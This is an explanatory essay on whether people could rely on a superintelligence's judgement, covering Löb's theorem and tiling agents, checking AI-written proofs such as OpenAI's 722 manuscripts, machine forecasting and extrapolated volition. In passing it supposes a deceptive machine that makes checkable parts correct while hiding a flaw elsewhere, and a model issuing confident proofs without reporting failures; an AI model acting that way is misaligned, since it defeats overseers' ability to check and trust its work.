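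They would also have to act quickly. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, the five years between the Californian water agency's checks would bring as much change as 50 years at today's pace. A government would have to review its plans every six months to keep up as well as the agency does now, yet new treaties and institutions often take years to negotiate. It could move faster by letting AI systems make more of the decisions, if it had good reason to trust them.

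## Relying on the judgement of more capable minds

A patient who needs a kidney transplant finds out whether the surgeon is competent and wants her to recover, then leaves the details of the operation to him. People might likewise not need to foresee a superintelligence's inventions or understand its plans if they had good reason to rely on its judgement. They would have to approve a mind whose actions they cannot predict, check answers they could not have found, and decide how much to trust forecasts they cannot test for years. Medical schools, licensing bodies and the records of thousands of earlier operations help the patient judge her surgeon, but there are no such records for a superintelligence because none exists yet.

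### Approving a successor

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that whoever builds an agent smarter than themselves cannot predict its exact moves. A programmer who wants a superhuman chess program therefore has to give up on predicting its exact moves without a machine's help. The builder may also be a program deciding whether to replace itself or change its own code. It must then approve the new design without knowing exactly what its successor will see, think or do. Arbital calls reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection.

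Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It releases water only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms about rivers and concrete, that the release will not flood the town below. It is about to hand over to a faster program that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The old program cannot list the releases its successor will choose, so it has to prove something about all of them at once. Its argument would go like this:

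1. The new program will make a release only if it has proved from the axioms that the release is safe.
2. Whatever the axioms prove about releases is true.
3. Therefore every release the new program makes will be safe.

The old program cannot prove step 2 from these axioms, even though it already acts on them. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a proof that if a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. The old program can therefore trust its successor's proof that a release is safe only if it could have proved the same thing without its successor.

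Löb's proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself. Logicians can construct *S* so that it means "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". Now suppose the system trusts its own proofs about *P*. It can reason as follows:

1. If *S* is provable, then the system can prove what *S* means, namely "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
2. It can also prove that *S* is provable, by checking the proof of *S*.
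3. From these two it can prove *P*. So if *S* is provable, *P* is provable.
4. The system trusts its proofs of *P*. So if *S* is provable, *P* is true.
5. Step 4 is exactly what *S* means, so the system has just proved *S*.
6. *S* is therefore provable, and by step 4 *P* is true.

The system has proved *P* using only its trust in its own proofs of *P*. If it trusted its proofs of every statement, it would also prove "1 = 2", so a consistent system cannot trust all its own proofs.

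The old program could get round this by using stronger axioms, namely its successor's axioms plus the assumption that those axioms prove only truths. It could then approve the new program, but the new program, with its weaker axioms, could approve only a successor whose axioms were weaker still. A program that started with ten such assumptions could have ten generations of successors, but the last could not approve another.

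Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", named for the way each agent approves another much like itself, as similar tiles repeat across a floor. They found ways to let an endless line of equally strong agents approve one another, but considered the drawbacks of each method unacceptable in a finished solution. Too much trust in a successor can also leave a task undone. Suppose an agent must press a button once, at any time it likes. If it fully trusts its successor to make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job to the successor. If every later agent reasons the same way, none of them ever presses the button.

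In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a later approach, called logical induction, that does not require certainty. It gives probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has not had time to settle, such as a 10% chance that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. They proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that its future self will give a claim a probability of at least 90%, it gives the claim at least about 90% now. It also becomes confident that no proof of a given practical length will derive a contradiction from its axioms.

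This shows that a reasoner can trust a better-informed version of itself without running into the problem that Löb's theorem poses for self-trust. But the method is far too slow to run, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes. It also concerns beliefs, not actions, and a future self is an easier case than a stranger. Someone deciding whether to obey a superintelligence needs to know what it wants as well as whether it is well informed.

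People who approve today's AI systems do not run into Löb's theorem, because they do not ask for proof. The systems are neural networks that nobody designed line by line, and their makers approve them after testing how they behave. The tests may be good evidence, but unlike a proof about every future action, they leave open how a system will behave in untested situations after its release.

If the old program can keep running, it could also check the new program's proof line by line before each release, which Löb's theorem does not rule out. It would then accept the conclusion because it had checked that particular proof, without trusting its successor's proofs in general.

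### Checking what one could not have found

In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk in which, according to a well-known account, he said nothing at all. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one side of the blackboard and multiplied two numbers on the other:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

The results matched, and the audience applauded. Cole reportedly said later that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Trying each prime number in turn would have taken more than 10 million divisions, but checking the answer took only 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The audience could be certain that Cole was right without being able to do what he had done, and the check would have worked equally well if the answer had come from a fraud or a machine.

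Many answers are easier to check than to find, such as a solved crossword, a key that opens a lock or a timetable without clashes. But some answers have no quick check. If a superhuman chess program recommends a move as the best on the board, nobody knows a quick way to confirm it in general, because the claim is about every possible reply.

A mathematical proof is meant to be checkable in Cole's way, although checking a long one may take experts years. Software can now do much of this work if mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean, which breaks the argument into steps small enough for a computer to confirm. Writing such a version used to be extremely slow. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to write one for Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, producing about 13 million lines of code, and by November the company said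 it could do the same work in 30 hours.

### The 722 manuscripts

The largest trial of this kind of checking so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an AI model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Some of the results are remarkable if they are correct. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who had proved the result about the Riemann hypothesis would have won "an instant Fields Medal".

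Most of the results had no machine-checked proof when OpenAI released them, so readers had to judge those by older means. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's own repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had machine-checked proofs. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, though the two may have counted different things.

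OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but that figure includes only problems found by then, and few people can have read many of the papers closely.

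Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help readers decide how much to trust an unchecked proof, since a model that reports when it cannot solve a problem deserves more trust than one that always produces a confident proof and leaves others to reject the incorrect ones.

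OpenAI's confidence in a proof is a poor substitute for checking it. In February 2026, the company published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but that one that OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be wrong. By August, the company had changed its practice for a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which each of the ten arguments had a Lean certificate.

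A Lean certificate also needs some human judgement. The computer confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. A month before the large release, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the code does contain a genuine solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but no computer had checked the argument that readers saw in the paper.

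Many readers could not follow the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper about one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Despite the bad writing, people could understand most of the mathematics if somebody explained it well. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had told OpenAI that people would need time to do this.

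Until they do, a reader with a sound certificate knows that a theorem is true and little else. One of the manuscripts concerns multiplying large square tables of numbers, which computers do constantly. With the school method, doubling the width of the tables makes the work take eight times as long. With the best earlier theoretical method it took about 5.2 times as long, and the new result, which thezvi lists among the most important, would reduce this to about 4.8. Someone who trusted a certificate for the result could safely use that bound in a proof, but would not know what idea led to the improvement, whether that idea could go further, or whether anyone could turn it into a faster program. Cole's audience were in the same position, since the multiplication did not show how he had found the factors.

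Mathematicians have long relied on results that none of them fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, roughly a complete catalogue of the basic forms of symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages written by many people. According to Quanta Magazine, the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version in November 2026 and said it had found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. For work like this, a machine check is a clear improvement on trusting colleagues who have each read a part.

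### Why plans are harder to check

Few decisions outside mathematics allow such a check. If a machine predicts that a city will need a second airport by 2060, readers can check its arithmetic and sources, but they have to wait until 2060 to learn whether the prediction was right. If the machine gave a probability of, say, 30%, a single outcome won't show whether that figure was right, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

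A plan for avoiding disaster is a claim about everything that might happen. To prove the plan safe, people must first state exactly what counts as safe and how the relevant part of the world works, and they may get either one wrong. The dam program could produce a flawless proof from axioms that leave out earthquakes, and an earthquake would still flood the town. Experts could check the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem against one that mathematicians had already written down precisely, but nobody has a precise statement of what would make the future go well.

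People could still ask a superintelligence for plans they can check, just as Drexler chose stiff materials whose behaviour he could calculate. They might insist on a bridge whose loads an ordinary engineer can work out, or a medicine that doctors can test on volunteers before anyone depends on it. They would have to turn down some better plans because nobody could check them. A deceptive machine could also make every checkable part correct and put the flaw elsewhere.

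### Machine forecasters

When people cannot check a forecast, they can look at the forecaster's record. Since 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute has run ForecastBench, a test that compares forecasts by AI systems with forecasts by people. The questions concern events that have not happened yet, so the AI systems cannot have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best AI model it had tested. AI models had already overtaken the general public. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

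Metaculus, a forecasting website, has held tournaments in which AI systems compete against one another and against a team of professional forecasters. The professionals were still clearly ahead in the second quarter of 2025. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic entered a separate Metaculus contest meant for people and came eighth among more than 500 entrants. These results predate the models of 2026, which are far more capable in other fields, so machines probably forecast better now than these results suggest.

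Both tests mainly cover the near future. Questions in the Metaculus tournaments usually close within a few months. ForecastBench includes some that will take years to settle, but it began in 2024, so it cannot yet have graded a ten-year forecast. Even by 2030, a system that had answered thousands of three-month questions would have no results for 25-year ones.

More short-term results would not fill this gap, because forecasters who do equally well over months could do very differently over decades. Suppose a machine has learned patterns that let it predict politics well, and that each month events have some chance of making those patterns obsolete. The table shows how likely the patterns are to survive.

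| Chance of breaking in any month | Still hold after 3 months | Still hold after 1 year | Still hold after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 74% |
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 5% |

A tournament of three-month questions could reveal little difference between these two cases, even though the machine's forecasts for the next 25 years would probably be useful in one and nearly worthless in the other. Tetlock and colleagues found a similar contrast between their nuclear specialists and their border forecasters. Researchers could test a machine over a longer period by training it only on text from before 1990 and asking it about 2015. Keeping later knowledge out of the training text would be hard, though, and the test would cover only decades in which humans did the inventing.

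A forecaster that many people trust also affects what happens. Suppose that depositors will panic if a respected machine gives their bank more than a 50% chance of failing, and will otherwise stay calm. The bank has a 95% chance of failing if they panic and a 5% chance if they stay calm. The machine could announce either 95% or 5%, and either forecast would be accurate. The depositors couldn't tell from its record for accuracy which one it would choose, so they would also have to trust its aims.

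### How far a superintelligence could see

Some of what people cannot foresee may be impossible for any mind to foresee. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) considers an objection by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence argued that as one predicts further ahead, errors build up and exact simulation requires exponentially more computation. He concluded that more computing power stops helping beyond some point, which limits how intelligent anything can be.

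*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) works out an example. An object's position each second depends on its position the second before:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9

The rule involves no chance, but tiny errors grow quickly. Someone who measures the starting position, 0.5 metres, to within a ten-billionth of a metre can predict where the object will be for about 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more precise extends this to 74 seconds, and each further millionfold improvement would add about 25 more. Even measuring to within the Planck length, which the paper takes as the smallest measurable distance, would extend the prediction to only about two and a half minutes. The paper cites research suggesting that the same effect will always limit local weather forecasts to about 15 or 16 days.

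From this the paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly more capable than people. This goes too far, because intelligence is useful for more than seeing further ahead. As the paper points out, a trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate a market, and a chess player who finds a better move only one time in 20 could win 60 to 70% of the games. Some broad forecasts are also possible even when the details are unpredictable. In the paper's example, a rough measurement is enough to know that the object will always stay between −2 and 2.

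Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other entrants were about events 100 days away, though they could spend only a few hours a day on the questions. People seem to handle about three causes at once when they imagine how a situation will develop, and a machine could handle far more. It might also find patterns in subjects that now look unpredictable. As an early sign of this, Sotala mentions programs that used people's Facebook likes to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did.

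He also draws on research into human expertise, which finds that weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts tend not to. The better experts face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out. A superintelligence could replace some of this practice by studying records, as AlphaGo learned partly from old games. But there are no records of how decisions about superintelligence turned out, so it too would have little feedback on the questions people would most like to ask it.

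Some of history may be too sensitive to small accidents to predict. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No observer in 1880, however intelligent, could have had the measurements needed to answer that. Sotala replies that a capable agent does not need a complete plan from the beginning. A chess master cannot work out the whole game before the first move but still wins by responding better as the game goes on. Similarly, a machine that failed to foresee a terrorist attack might predict the attack's consequences better than anyone else.

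This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence could not be powerful. It also means that people who hope to rely on a superintelligence could not ask it for a reliable plan for the next century, check the plan and then carry it out themselves. They would have to keep relying on the machine as events unfolded, so they would need confidence in how it would decide questions that neither they nor it could list beforehand.

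### Choosing a procedure instead of an answer

Lawyers face a small version of this problem when they write a will. A woman who wants to help the sick in 2080 could name a hospital, but it may have closed by then. She could instead leave the money to whichever hospital her trustees judge most in need. That way she decides how the hospital will be chosen without having to choose it herself.

Yudkowsky proposed something similar for superintelligence in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The machine's makers would tell it to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. They would not give it a list of human values, because the list would contain their own mistakes. The machine would act on the wishes that most of these improved people shared and hold back where they disagreed. If Athenians of the fifth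 century BC had fixed their values in a machine, it might have preserved slavery for ever. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, it would have worked out what the Athenians would have thought of slavery after learning and reflecting much more.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this whole approach indirect normativity. His main argument for it is that a superintelligence could answer most questions better than people could, including what is worth doing, so people should leave as much as possible for it to work out. He also discusses telling a superintelligence to do whatever is morally right. That would avoid relying on human wishes, but it might produce results that no human wanted, or nothing at all if there are no moral facts.

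Somebody has to choose the extrapolation procedure, and that choice requires some of the understanding people lack. The designers must decide whose wishes count, how much each person learns and in what order, and what makes a change of mind an improvement rather than a corruption. A devout person who reads philosophy before scripture may end up with different convictions from one who reads scripture first. Small choices like these could lead to very different futures, and the designers could not tell which choice would lead to which future. They might let the machine make these choices too, but they would then need a procedure for how it makes them.

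A defender can answer that people can often judge a procedure more reliably than its result. A spectator at a trial may have no idea whether the accused is guilty but can see that the judge has taken a bribe. The comparison is only partly helpful, because people learned what makes a trial fair by finding out why courts had convicted innocent people, whereas nobody has seen an extrapolation of human wishes go wrong. Designers could test the procedure on the past, for instance by giving it only the opinions of doctors in 1840 and seeing whether it concluded that they would come to favour washing their hands. A success would be encouraging, though in that case the designers would already know the right answer from history.

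Yudkowsky also considered letting someone review the predicted outcome before the machine acted and stop the machine if the outcome was terrible. Vetoing an outcome takes less understanding than planning one, and a veto might prevent an obvious catastrophe. But the person using it might judge the outcome no better than the eleventh-century reader judged the sketch of an air conditioner.
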